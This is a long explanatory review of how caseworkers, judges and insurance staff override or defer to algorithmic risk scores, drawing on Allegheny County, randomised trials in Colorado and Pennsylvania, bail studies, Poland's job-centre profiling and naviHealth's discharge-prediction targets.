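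A smaller gap is not necessarily a better result, because children in one group may really be in more danger. To judge that, researchers would need to know which decisions were right. Cheng and colleagues counted a screen-in as accurate if the child left home within two years or somebody reported the child again within two months, and a screen-out as accurate if neither happened. On this measure, the tool alone first scored 51.0% and the workers 46.5%. With the corrected data, the workers scored 50.4% and the tool 48.4%, and the researchers withdrew any claim about which was more accurate. A more basic problem with the measure is that screening a child in changes what happens to the child next. Nobody knows what would have happened to a child whom workers screened out if the tool had screened that child in, so nobody can say how many of the tool's errors workers catch in ordinary use, or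 how many they add.

### What workers knew, and the pressure to agree

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors at the hotline. They saw staff use judgement that can only be inferred from the statistics. In one case the score seemed high mainly because of the father's records, but staff overrode it because the call screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative. The tool had no information about the visit, and staff screened the report in. Workers also discounted scores they thought were high only because separated parents kept reporting each other.

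Most of these workers knew very little about how the tool produced its scores, and one asked the interviewer to explain it. The county had published the details online but deliberately gave staff little information, because the designers feared that workers would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. Workers experimented instead, guessing scores before running the tool, or running it with and without a relative to see how the number changed. Snow's interviews had suggested that people who combine a tool with their own judgement tend to understand roughly how it works. The Allegheny workers combined the two without much understanding, perhaps because they knew their cases and records well enough to see when a score didn't fit.

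Some workers felt pressure to follow the score. Others were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required, and workers felt that managers discounted their feedback on the tool. Kawakami and colleagues treat such pressure as separate from trust, because a worker may follow a score she doesn't believe. Despite the pressure, supervisors in Cheng and colleagues' original data overrode the tool and screened out 21% of the children whose scores called for a mandatory screen-in.

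A more recent study, Wildeman's *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and also found that they seldom changed a decision to fit the score. They paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with the algorithm, they said it gave too much weight to the past and lacked context.

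### Families outside the check

Parents cannot ask for an override, and an Associated Press investigation published by the Pulitzer Center reported that families and their lawyers were not allowed to know the scores. If a supervisor accepts a mistaken flag, the people best placed to correct it don't know it exists. In another 2022 study, summarised in the county's research review, 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others discussed such tools and were mostly negative about them. They feared wider surveillance, thought the money would do more good if given to families, and wanted those families to have a say in how agencies use the tools.

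Workers' decisions also help produce the data that the tool uses. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports the argument that heavy surveillance of some families, and arbitrary decisions about them, become embedded in the Allegheny tool. Earlier contact with child welfare counts towards the score, so a needless investigation can make a family look riskier later. The outcome that the tool was trained to predict, removal from home, is also a decision, made by officials and a judge. Overriding one score does not break this feedback loop. Workers are also inconsistent with one another. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that senior call screeners persistently screened in more reports than their colleagues, so a family's chances depend partly on which screener takes the call.

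The county replies that its staff were also inconsistent before it introduced the tool. At that time, nearly half of the lowest-risk reports led to an investigation, while about a quarter of the highest-risk reports did not. Erin Dalton, the department's director, argues in NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle* that nobody should have to make some 15,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information". The county also says critics in the discussion groups had not seen the evidence that the tool reduces racial gaps. One study it cites, by Katherine Rittenhouse and two co-authors, found that the gap in screening among the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. The field experiment *Better Together?* (2025) found a reduction elsewhere, among low-scoring children.

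The point about inconsistency is strong because the fair comparison is with what hotline staff did before. The evidence on race in Allegheny is more mixed than the county suggests. Fogliato and colleagues found no change in the racial gap during the tool's first 17 months. Rittenhouse's study included a later version, which may explain why its result differed, but both of her co-authors belonged to the team that built the tool. Stanford University researchers commissioned by the county estimated that the gap in investigations had shrunk by a third, but this result was not statistically significant. None of these findings addresses the complaint that families cannot see or contest a score.

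### The tool in 2026

The studies of workers' overrides cover the hotline from 2016 to 2021. The county still used the tool in October 2026, when the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* described the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. Staff use the score and their own expertise to choose among an investigation, an offer of services and less intrusive support. The department runs the tool itself. It has paid for outside evaluations and obtained an outside ethical analysis, which found the tool appropriate largely because it was more accurate than earlier methods.

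The override rules have changed. By 2024, a score of 18 to 20 set the default to screening in if the household had a child under 16, and a score of 1 to 12 set it to screening out if every child was at least seven. In both cases the call screener saw a label instead of a number. Supervisors could override either default, and the county says they did so regularly. In 2016 and 2017, when workers caught many children whose scores were too low because of a fault, a low score was only advice. A similar fault today could set the default to screening out for some such children, and the earlier results don't show whether workers would catch as many of them.

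In 2024 the county also planned to teach new staff how the tool works and to tell call screeners when their overrides had improved or weakened "performance". This could help screeners learn when they are right to disagree with the tool, which they rarely find out now. But if the county judges performance by the outcome the tool predicts, the feedback could also teach them to agree with the tool.

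## Controlled studies of workers who may disregard a risk score

The Allegheny studies do not show how children would have fared if the same workers had handled similar cases in the same months without a score. In a before-and-after comparison, a change in staff, policies or the mix of reports can look like an effect of the tool.

A randomised trial decides by chance which families' scores workers may see, so the two groups of families should be much alike at the start. If children in one group later do better, and the difference is too large to put down to luck, the score is the likely reason. Researchers have run such trials in three American counties where staff could disregard the score.

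### A trial that counted children's injuries

*Better Together?*, by the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, describes a trial in a Colorado county that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services identifies as Larimer County. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five social workers met to review new reports of abuse or neglect. A team read the caller's account aloud, looked up the family's records and talked until everyone agreed whether to send an investigator. The teams sent one for about 30% of reports.

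The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022. A computer randomly assigned each family to one of two groups the first time somebody reported the family, and the family stayed in that group after any later report. Teams could see scores for only one group. The February 2026 version of the paper covers 4,681 children.

The team behind Allegheny's tool also built this one, which used the same 1-to-20 scale to predict removal from home. The score was based mostly on the family's past contact with child welfare, nearly all of which workers could look up themselves, and did not include the new allegation. Managers encouraged teams to check the score but did not require it, and they trained workers not to decide on the score alone. For instance, state law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no record and therefore a low score. Teams wrote down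 the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

Grimon and Mills then linked the children to hospital records from across the state, which provide a more independent test than the agency's own files. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. An earlier version of the paper reported a fall of 29%. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7 times in 100, which narrowly misses the usual cut-off of 5 in 100. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also improved, narrowly meeting the cut-off. Grimon and Mills had specified the six outcomes in advance, but not this way of combining them. They detected no effect on new reports or removals, but the trial was too small to detect even a large change in removals.

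These results are encouraging but fragile. One check supports them. For about a tenth of the children in the group with scores, the score was temporarily unavailable when workers tried to open it, and these children did no better than those in the other group.

### Better choices without following the score

Teams that saw the tool did not investigate more high-scoring children, and the total number of investigations did not change either, so the tool does not seem to have worked by changing whom teams investigated. Many high-scoring families already had an open case or a recent investigation, so another visit might have added little.

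Seeing a score changed which children the teams picked out. Investigators found an injury on about 11% of the children they visited when the team could see a score, compared with 6% when it could not. Children whom teams screened out with a score also had slightly fewer of the worrying hospital visits afterwards, which suggests that teams were better at recognising families they could leave alone. When teams could see a score, their notes mentioned siblings and custody somewhat more often and contained more words about time, such as "new" and "prior". Grimon and Mills think the score spared workers some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. Almost all the benefit came from difficult cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

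The result for Black children is striking but rests on very few families. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to screen in a low-scoring Black child than a low-scoring child who was not Black. With the score, the two rates were about the same. The trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23. Since the average report covered more than two children, 23 children might come from only about ten families.

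Grimon and Mills could not include a group in which the software decided alone, because a high score does not always meet the legal test for an investigation. Instead, they estimated what would have happened if the tool had screened in the 30% of children with the highest scores, using assumptions that favoured the tool. Children's health was still slightly better when workers used the score, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The paper's summary therefore overstates the result when it says that people and the algorithm together would outperform automation. The evidence on who gets investigated is firmer. The tool alone would have screened in significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without the score, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm.

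The trial also gives a rough check on whether workers were right to override the score. Among children with the top score of 20 whom teams screened out, later harm was far above average when the team had not seen the score, but close to average when it had. So workers who saw a 20 and still screened the child out seem to have had good reason in most cases. The numbers are small, but they are some evidence against a mandatory rule like Allegheny's, because workers who saw the score were already identifying many of the children such a rule would catch.

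### Supervisors in Northampton County

Supervisors' decisions in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, moved closer to the score than the Colorado teams' decisions did. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals there over 14 months. The supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny, and for some children they received a risk score alongside the usual records.

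Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes. In StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, Baron describes the tool as a nudge to pay particular attention to a family, with no instruction about what to do.

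The fall in later reports is the more useful result. The score predicts removal from home, so when supervisors place more high-scoring children in foster care, they make the prediction come true, whether or not those children needed to leave. Fewer later reports suggest that the extra attention did some good, but they are weaker evidence than hospital records because a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that people were reporting.

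### What caseworkers said when they saw the score

The third trial took place in Douglas County, Colorado. The Centre for Social Data Analytics (2020), the Auckland research group that built the tool, had first scored old reports from the county. It found that staff had screened out a large proportion of the children with the highest scores and screened in a large proportion of those with the lowest. The staff may have been making mistakes, or they may have known things the score left out.

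Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman published the results of the trial in *Algorithms and Decision-Making* (2025). Teams with the score became slightly more likely to screen in high-risk cases, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that these teams spent about 5% less time on each referral. The trial could not establish whether children were safer. The pandemic disrupted it, and Grimon and Mills point out that the teams shown scores on a given day were chosen at random, so a family reported twice could end up in both groups.

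The transcripts that Martin Eiermann, Wildeman and two co-authors analysed come from this trial. The county filmed some of the meetings, and the 41 usable recordings covered 207 reports. Some teams had no access to the score. The others reviewed the family's history and the new report, reached a view, and only then opened the score.

The researchers found no significant link between a report's score and the team's decision, and only two cases in which a high score changed the outcome, both times leading to more scrutiny of the family. In one, a team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse that lacked important details. A score of 16 led a caseworker to point out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker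 felt uncomfortable with the decision and alerted the colleagues handling that case.

Teams disregarded the middle scores and also found them frustrating. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another described such scores as useless. The screen also showed the percentage of children at each score who later left home. Teams could have used these percentages to set a threshold, but they discussed only the number from 1 to 20.

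When a score contradicted their judgement, the caseworkers looked for reasons why the tool might be wrong. They objected that it relied on the past and lacked context, and they suspected that it gave too much weight to things like a parent's drinking. One team screened out a child with a score of 19 because the parents' substance use was in the past and the agency had already investigated it. Nobody treated the tool as a threat to their professional authority or tried to obstruct it. However, this was early in the tool's use, and the caseworkers knew researchers were watching.

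### Independent judgement or closed minds

These transcripts could describe professionals who know their cases better than the software does, or people who have made up their minds.

Many of the caseworkers' objections were correct about how the tool worked. It relied on historical records and could not take the new allegation into account. In one meeting, caseworkers suggested that a score was too high because it counted old allegations against a biological parent the child no longer stayed with overnight. They were right to consider that kind of detail, which the score could not reflect.

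But they applied these objections unevenly. The researchers never saw anyone question a score that agreed with the team, even though it came from the same old records and lacked the same context. Snow found a similar pattern in her interviews. Caseworkers also misunderstood the tool. Some expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, which the tool did not use. In one exchange, a caseworker guessed that a family would score 8, heard that the score was 15, asked about the family's history and said they would stick with 8.

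The lack of a statistical link between scores and investigations doesn't settle the question either. There were so few reports that the estimate is compatible with a ten-point higher score multiplying the odds of an investigation by anything from about 0.4 to 1.8. A weak link can also be misleading, since teams in Larimer County made better choices without investigating more high-scoring children. To tell good judgement from stubbornness in Douglas County, researchers would have to know what happened to the children whose scores the teams explained away, which the transcripts don't record. Hospital records are available for children in Larimer County, and they suggest that teams there were usually right when they saw a high score and still left the family alone.

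### Why the results differ

When teams saw the score may explain part of the difference between the two Colorado counties. Teams in Larimer looked at it after hearing the allegation and then deliberated, while teams in Douglas deliberated first. The score can change which questions a team asks if they see it before the discussion, but afterwards it can only confirm or challenge their answer. No trial has compared the two arrangements directly. Seeing the score late also protects workers from simply adopting it, so an agency may have to give up some of the tool's influence to keep their judgement independent.

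In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023 in a large county in the western United States where, because of a technical limitation, teams could see scores in morning sessions but not in the afternoon. Teams with access screened in fewer low-risk reports and chose a less intrusive response for some of the families they did screen in. They treated higher-risk reports much as before. These effects were small and faded over time, and Vaithianathan, whose team built the Allegheny tool, had no obvious reason to play them down. A short trial could therefore overstate what a score will do once staff have settled into their routines. It could also understate the effect if managers gradually put more pressure on staff to follow the score.

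### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

The three trials show what happens when workers get a score that they may disregard, but they provide much less evidence on whether each override improves on the tool. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined that question for bail judges in a large American city. The judges received a recommendation to release or detain each defendant before trial and often overrode it.

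The study compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so a judge is not penalised simply for being more lenient. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the researchers estimate how many would have missed court or been rearrested if she had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores instead. Nobody knows what a defendant in jail would have done if free, but the court assigned cases almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use the conduct of people whom lenient judges released to estimate how similar people whom strict judges detained would have behaved.

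On this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than they would have by overriding it at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The 10% who did better than the algorithm also made fairer decisions.

The better judges would have been hard to pick out in advance. They had similar demographics, politics and years of experience to the others, and they overrode the algorithm about as often and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. A court that monitored only override rates could not have told the two groups apart. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, which was the one notable difference in background.

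The more skilled judges seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the less skilled judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for serious violence while on release, they detained more low-risk people. Some practitioners in Snow's interviews described the same reaction to a case that had recently gone wrong. Angelova and colleagues call this part of their evidence suggestive, but it weakens a central claim in the argument for discretion, because knowing more than the tool helps only if the worker can tell which of the extra facts matter.

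The bail results don't contradict the Colorado ones, because the two studies make different comparisons. Larimer's workers did better with a score than without one, and the bail judges could have done so too while still doing worse than the algorithm alone. The law also tells bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which the algorithm predicts, while a child protection team must also ask whether the allegation meets a legal standard and whether a visit would help. The Larimer teams made decisions together, and the tool left out the new allegation, so they always had at least one relevant fact that the tool did not use. Grimon and Mills suggest that keeping some information out of a tool may be essential if people are to add anything to it. This explanation is reasonable, but their trial did not vary the information the tool used.

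### When overrides are limited

A bail judge can override an algorithm as often as she likes, but many workers cannot, because each override uses up a scarce place on a programme or some of a supervisor's patience. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) model a worker who has a fixed number of overrides to spend over a fixed number of cases. Whenever she sees that an override would help someone, she must decide whether to use one or save it for a later case.

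The best policy is to use an override when the gain is at least the expected value of saving it. Suppose a worker has one override left and two cases to go. An override would achieve nothing in half of all cases and bring an average gain of 10 in the other half. Saving the override is then worth 5 on average, so she should use it on the first case only if the gain there is at least 5. If every useful override brings a gain of exactly 10, she should use it on the first case where it would help. If instead nine out of ten useful overrides bring a gain of 1 and the tenth brings 91, the average is still 10 and the threshold is still 5, but she should pass up a gain of 1 on the first case and save the override for a possible gain of 91 on the second.

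Pokharel and colleagues prove this more generally. For a broad family of distributions, how often the worker should override depends on the shape of the distribution of gains and not on their size, so doubling every gain would not change how often she overrides. When a few cases matter far more than the rest, as when a housing place averts an immediate danger, she should be patient and save her overrides for them.

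The researchers compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers place households in emergency shelter or in scarcer transitional housing. They inferred a standard rule from past placements and counted placements that deviated from it as overrides. Caseworkers shifted their overrides towards a service when households had recently left it and freed places, as the model predicts. Caseworkers also overrode the rule more on Mondays and early in the financial year, although staffing and intake schedules could explain that.

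The model assumes that the worker can see how much good an override would do, and the bail study suggests that many decision-makers cannot. The model also shows a weakness in relying on individual overrides when a tool is wrong about a whole class of people. If a bad threshold harms 500 clients a little and a caseworker has 20 overrides, she can help at most 20 of them. Under the model, she should save her overrides for the worst cases, so most of the 500 would get the tool's result.

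### Workers whose employers let them disagree

The employers in the Colorado trials had told staff to use their own judgement, and nobody in Larimer faced professional consequences for not reading the score. Baron describes the Northampton score in similar terms. The trials measured whether information helped workers protect children, a goal the agencies said they shared. They did not test a tool that saved the agency money but left clients worse off, or compare workers who faced consequences for disagreeing with workers who did not. They therefore cannot show whether a caseworker who disregards a score of 12 among colleagues would do the same if her manager counted overrides. Even in Douglas County, one team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision to screen out a report "because of the score".

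A second study of bail judges comes closer to testing the effect of pressure, although the pressure came from voters, not an employer. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant just before the vote, then returned to their usual decisions shortly afterwards. Defendants who came to court in those weeks were more likely to go to jail, with little benefit to public safety, since missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed.

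## Poland: an override for job-centre staff that was hardly used

From 2014 to 2019, job centres throughout Poland used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, and a person's group determined what help they could get. The counsellors who ran the software could change any result, much as the child protection teams in the American trials could disregard a score. But the Polish software recorded every change and required a written reason, and counsellors accepted almost all of its results.

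### The questionnaire and the three profiles

Polish job centres could help far fewer people than qualified for support. In 2011, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people got training, subsidised work or similar support. Yet just before the reform, about 90% of the unemployed belonged to groups that the law prioritised. Local governments ran the job centres, so the labour ministry could not tell them whom to choose. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) argues that the ministry used the software to regain some control over those choices.

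The software used a questionnaire with 24 questions. It filled in eight answers from the person's registration record, including age, sex, education and time out of work. The counsellor asked the other 16 questions in an interview and ticked the answers on her screen. Each answer was worth between 0 and 8 points, and a higher total was supposed to mean that the person was less employable.

The sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska show in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (2020) how much the scoring depended on attitudes. People who had registered mainly to get health insurance received 4 points, while those who wanted help finding work received none. People who expected the job centre to find them a job lost 7 points. Women received one point for their sex. Willingness to work without a contract counted as a good sign, although Polish labour law requires a written contract.

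The total determined the person's profile. The shares in the table come from Niklas, in *Profiling the unemployed* (2018).

| Profile | Points | Share of the unemployed | Help available | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0–22 | 2% | Mainly job placement; training or a business grant if staff could justify it | Job search |
| Second | 23–59 | 65% | The widest range, including training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs | Job search and taking part in programmes, with penalties for refusing |
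| Third | 60 or more | 33% | No regular programmes, only optional or outsourced ones that hardly existed | None to look for work |

The third profile excluded an estimated 300,000 to 400,000 people a year from most programmes, but they kept free health insurance without having to look for work. Nobody could appeal against a profile. Scott, Wang and colleagues (2022) report that people who refused profiling lost their status as unemployed.

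The ministry adjusted the formula to put 20% of people in the first profile, 60% in the second and 20% in the third, rather than basing the boundaries between profiles on evidence about people's needs. In 2015 it quietly changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, concluded that the tool failed basic methodological standards, partly because its designers had fitted the formula to assumptions made in advance. This makes it hard to say what a correct profile would have been, or how many of the results a good counsellor should have changed.

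Ministry officials and frontline staff from eight job centres wrote the system's questionnaire and the first version of its scoring, and a statistician joined later with a narrow task. Officials and some of the professionals kept much of the discretion that Bovens and Zouridis expected to pass to technical specialists. The job-centre staff on the team found the tool useful partly because it reduced the number of people with access to scarce programmes. They believed that many of those it excluded had registered only for health insurance. Giving professionals a say in a tool's design does not protect clients if the professionals share the organisation's reasons for turning clients away.

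### How often counsellors changed a profile

To change a profile, a counsellor had to type a justification. A highlighted message reminded her that the system recorded all changes, which the ministry could inspect. The software's result therefore stood unless she justified changing it. The ministry's handbook said staff could change a profile if a person's attitude did not seem to match his answers. This advice presented the override more as a defence against dishonest clients than against a faulty tool.

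Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (2018) that counsellors changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. They took the figure from a letter that the ministry sent to job-centre directors in 2015, so it covers at most about the system's first year and a half. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur later put the rate at below 4%, without explaining the difference.

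Counsellors knew they could disagree, since 49.3% of them had changed a profile at least once. But in 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. If a counsellor profiled each of them once, a rate of 0.58% would mean changing only one or two profiles.

Staff rarely used the override partly because they had little time. In December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes, and in 2015 more than two-thirds took four minutes or less, which allows at most 15 seconds for each of the 16 questions. One understaffed office saw 60 to 70 people a day. Writing a justification for an override could take much of the time available for the next client. Staff also feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned the decision, according to *Poland* (2019), an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions.

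Some counsellors may have left the results unchanged because they agreed with them. One called the third profile "a big plus" because she no longer had to spend time on people who might not want work. But agreement cannot be the whole explanation, because Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (2022) that staff were reluctant to override the tool even though they were critical of it. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres described profiling as useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed.

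### Why automation bias does not explain enough

Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that research on human oversight has concentrated on mental limitations such as automation bias and neglected the conditions in which people work. The article reports a mixed-methods study of the Polish tool and identifies four groups of factors that affect whether frontline staff can oversee a system: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Other work on the Polish tool illustrates each of them.

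The policy was ambiguous because the ministry gave counsellors the final say but also wanted every job centre to apply the same criteria. A counsellor who changed many profiles would have undermined that consistency. Local managers and working conditions also influenced how staff used the tool. In many areas staff effectively left the decision to the computer, while in others they treated its result as one part of a broader assessment. Counsellors often held interviews in offices they shared with colleagues, where a client might not want to mention an illness or a criminal record.

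Professionalism includes what a counsellor thinks her job requires. One experienced counsellor explained the most confusing question in her own words because clients did not understand it, while a colleague could just read it aloud. The technology was software that required an answer to every question and accepted only one main reason for registering, even if the client had several. It also included the green warning.

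Training people to doubt a computer may reduce automation bias, but many Polish counsellors already doubted it. They needed their employer to give them more time and some assurance that a reasonable override would not get them into trouble.

Both explanations can be true of the same counsellor, because someone with 15 seconds for each question can hardly form an independent view. The ministry could have separated the two explanations by dropping the written justification in some job centres and comparing the results, but it made every centre use the same software.

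### Choosing the answers instead of the result

The override rate also leaves out what counsellors did before the software produced a profile. The ministry feared that clients would give false answers to get more help, so it advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and its list of answers from them. A client therefore heard what sounded like an open question, answered in her own words, and did not see which box the counsellor ticked.

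One question asked what made it difficult for the person to take up work. Its 22 possible answers did not include homelessness or a criminal record, although clients mentioned both. Counsellors told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska about three ways of dealing with homeless clients. Some ticked the nearest answer. One counsellor chose "too much competition" if the problem seemed to be only the lack of an address, and poor job-seeking and self-presentation skills if the person was dirty. Others asked further questions until they found a listed problem that applied, such as poor health. The last way was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score.

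Counsellors also had to interpret conditional answers. If a man said he would commute three hours a day for a good enough wage, the counsellor had to decide whether that counted as willingness to commute. She might skip some questions because she thought she already knew the answers.

A counsellor could change a person's profile by ticking a different answer. Suppose a man has 60 points, 7 of them because the counsellor ticked that he expects the job centre to find him work. If she ticks instead that he has a chance of finding work but needs support, he drops to 53 points and moves from the third profile to the second. To change his profile afterwards, she would have to type a justification that the ministry could read.

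Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur confirm that caseworkers sometimes used the answers to influence the result. Nobody knows how often, since a slanted answer looks the same in the records as an honest one. The 0.58% therefore covers only open disagreement, and caseworkers may have departed from what the tool would otherwise have recommended in a much larger share of cases.

### When the law requires caseworkers to use a tool

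Workers in the United States also found ways around poorly fitting tools. For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Devansh Saxena and Shion Guha spent two years observing a child welfare agency whose caseworkers collected information about families and entered it into several algorithms. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, these tools helped to assess children's mental health needs and risk of sex trafficking, choose foster carers and set the carers' pay. The law required caseworkers to use the tools, although the workers had no statistical training and the tools often did not account for the limits the agency worked under.

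Saxena and Guha call much of what followed "repair work", the extra effort of restoring procedures and decisions that the algorithms had disrupted. Caseworkers did this while short of time and resources, as they were in the rest of their job. The Polish counsellor likewise had to make a homeless person's situation fit a form that had no place for it. In both countries, the employer got a completed record because the worker did the extra work of making the tool usable.

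Workers who must use a tool do not always have to accept its result, though some systems, such as Australia's for aged care, forbid overrides. A formal right to disagree is less useful, however, when a worker must spend all her spare time making the tool function. Saxena and Guha also found a simple tool that led to better outcomes for families. It was built around caseworkers' own decisions and took account of trauma, but the agency had to invest heavily in the conditions for using it properly.

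### Whether hidden discretion protects clients

A counsellor who chose the answers carefully might have been the only protection for an unemployed person with no right of appeal. She could keep someone who wanted training out of the third profile, or help someone too ill to work get into it, so that they kept their insurance without having to look for a job. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff sometimes adjusted results to what the client wanted. Openly overriding the result for the same person could have drawn the ministry's attention.

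But counsellors could use the same freedom against clients. Some put homeless people in the third profile regardless of their score, which cut them off from most help. These counsellors may have thought they were being realistic. Job centres also received extra money if more of their clients found work, and they could pay it out as staff bonuses. One manager told staff to "pick raisins", which meant giving places to motivated people from the first profile who were likely to succeed anyway. A client who never saw a wrong answer had little chance of correcting it.

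Hidden corrections also made the tool look better. In 2015 the ministry credited the algorithm with greatly reducing differences in how job-centre staff made decisions. But one counsellor might record a homeless man's problem as competition and another as poor health, and both entries would look like standard answers.

So hidden discretion probably protected some people, but only those who happened to have a sympathetic counsellor. Counsellors who used it also didn't have to answer to the client, which matters more here than answering to the ministry. The ministry could check counsellors through the official log of overrides, but the log gave the unemployed person no way to check the counsellor or the ministry. Showing clients the ticked answers and letting them ask for corrections would have been a better remedy than monitoring staff more closely, even if some clients had used the chance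 to improve their scores.

### How the system ended

The decisive challenges came from outside the job centres. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, took the ministry to court for refusing to disclose how profiling worked. In 2016 an administrative court ruled that the algorithm was public information, and the foundation published the questions and scoring rules. Some unemployed people then used this information to influence their results.

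Poland's Human Rights Commissioner, a public watchdog, brought the constitutional challenge. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the profiling rules breached the constitution because a ministerial regulation, rather than an act of parliament, specified which personal data the tool could use. The Tribunal also criticised the questionnaire for changing the regulation's list of factors. Both objections concerned how the state had authorised the use of personal data. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur point out that the mismatch between the law and the algorithm would have remained even if parliament had put the same list into a statute.

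The government could have tried to do that, but by then the Supreme Audit Office, which oversees public spending, had also found profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The government proposed an amendment to abolish the system, and profiling ended in 2019. The government had learned of counsellors' complaints through its own evaluation, but the Tribunal's ruling did not depend on those complaints or on how rarely staff had used the override.

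## United States health insurance: staff held to an algorithm's prediction

Managers at naviHealth, an American company that helps insurers decide how long to pay for care after a hospital stay, compared the total number of days a case manager's patients had spent in that care with the total the software had predicted. The Polish software, by contrast, recorded each override.

Most of those patients belonged to Medicare Advantage. Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, and under Medicare Advantage the government pays private insurers a set amount per person to provide the same cover. More than half of Medicare's members now use Medicare Advantage. After a three-day hospital stay, traditional Medicare typically pays for up to 100 days in a skilled nursing facility if the patient needs skilled care every day. A Medicare Advantage insurer must cover the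 same care, but it saves money if the patient leaves sooner. UnitedHealth Group, the largest of these insurers, bought naviHealth in 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

### From a prediction to a discharge date

Much of what the public knows about naviHealth's software, nH Predict, comes from four articles that Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT published in 2023. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces them. A case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis and other illnesses and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to get to the toilet. The software finds similar people in a database of 6 million past patients and estimates how much therapy the patient will need, how long they will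 stay and when they will leave.

The estimate describes how long similar patients stayed, which may differ from how long this patient needs care. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that some people leave a nursing home because they can't pay or have bad insurance, and the software learns from those departures too. An average will also be too short for many patients who are sicker than most. NaviHealth has published no study of how accurate its predictions are.

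Two managers described the official procedure in sworn statements filed with UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The case manager, whom the company calls a care coordinator, uses the prediction to help plan the patient's discharge and schedule her reviews of whether the stay is still medically necessary. At a review she can approve more days but can't refuse them. If she can't establish that the patient still qualifies, she refers the case to a medical director, a licensed physician, who decides. About 1,500 coordinators review continuing stays, and the company has about 122 full-time medical directors.

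So on paper, a case manager who thinks the prediction is too short can approve more time. But former employees told STAT that they had to ask for extensions and that physicians refused most of their requests.

A training document told case managers to mention a tentative discharge date to patients on their first visit, so that a refusal to pay would not surprise anyone, and to raise it again a day or two before the refusal. NaviHealth says it routinely shares the software's findings with patients and doctors. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents Medicare patients in Wisconsin, said her clients never saw the software's report, and that she often found it only after filing a legal complaint.

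### The 3% and 1% targets

Internal documents obtained by STAT show that in 2022 naviHealth wanted case managers to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the length the software projected. For 2023 the target was less than 1%. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so if the software projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, their combined stays were supposed to be less than 101 days. A staff presentation showed monthly results against the target.

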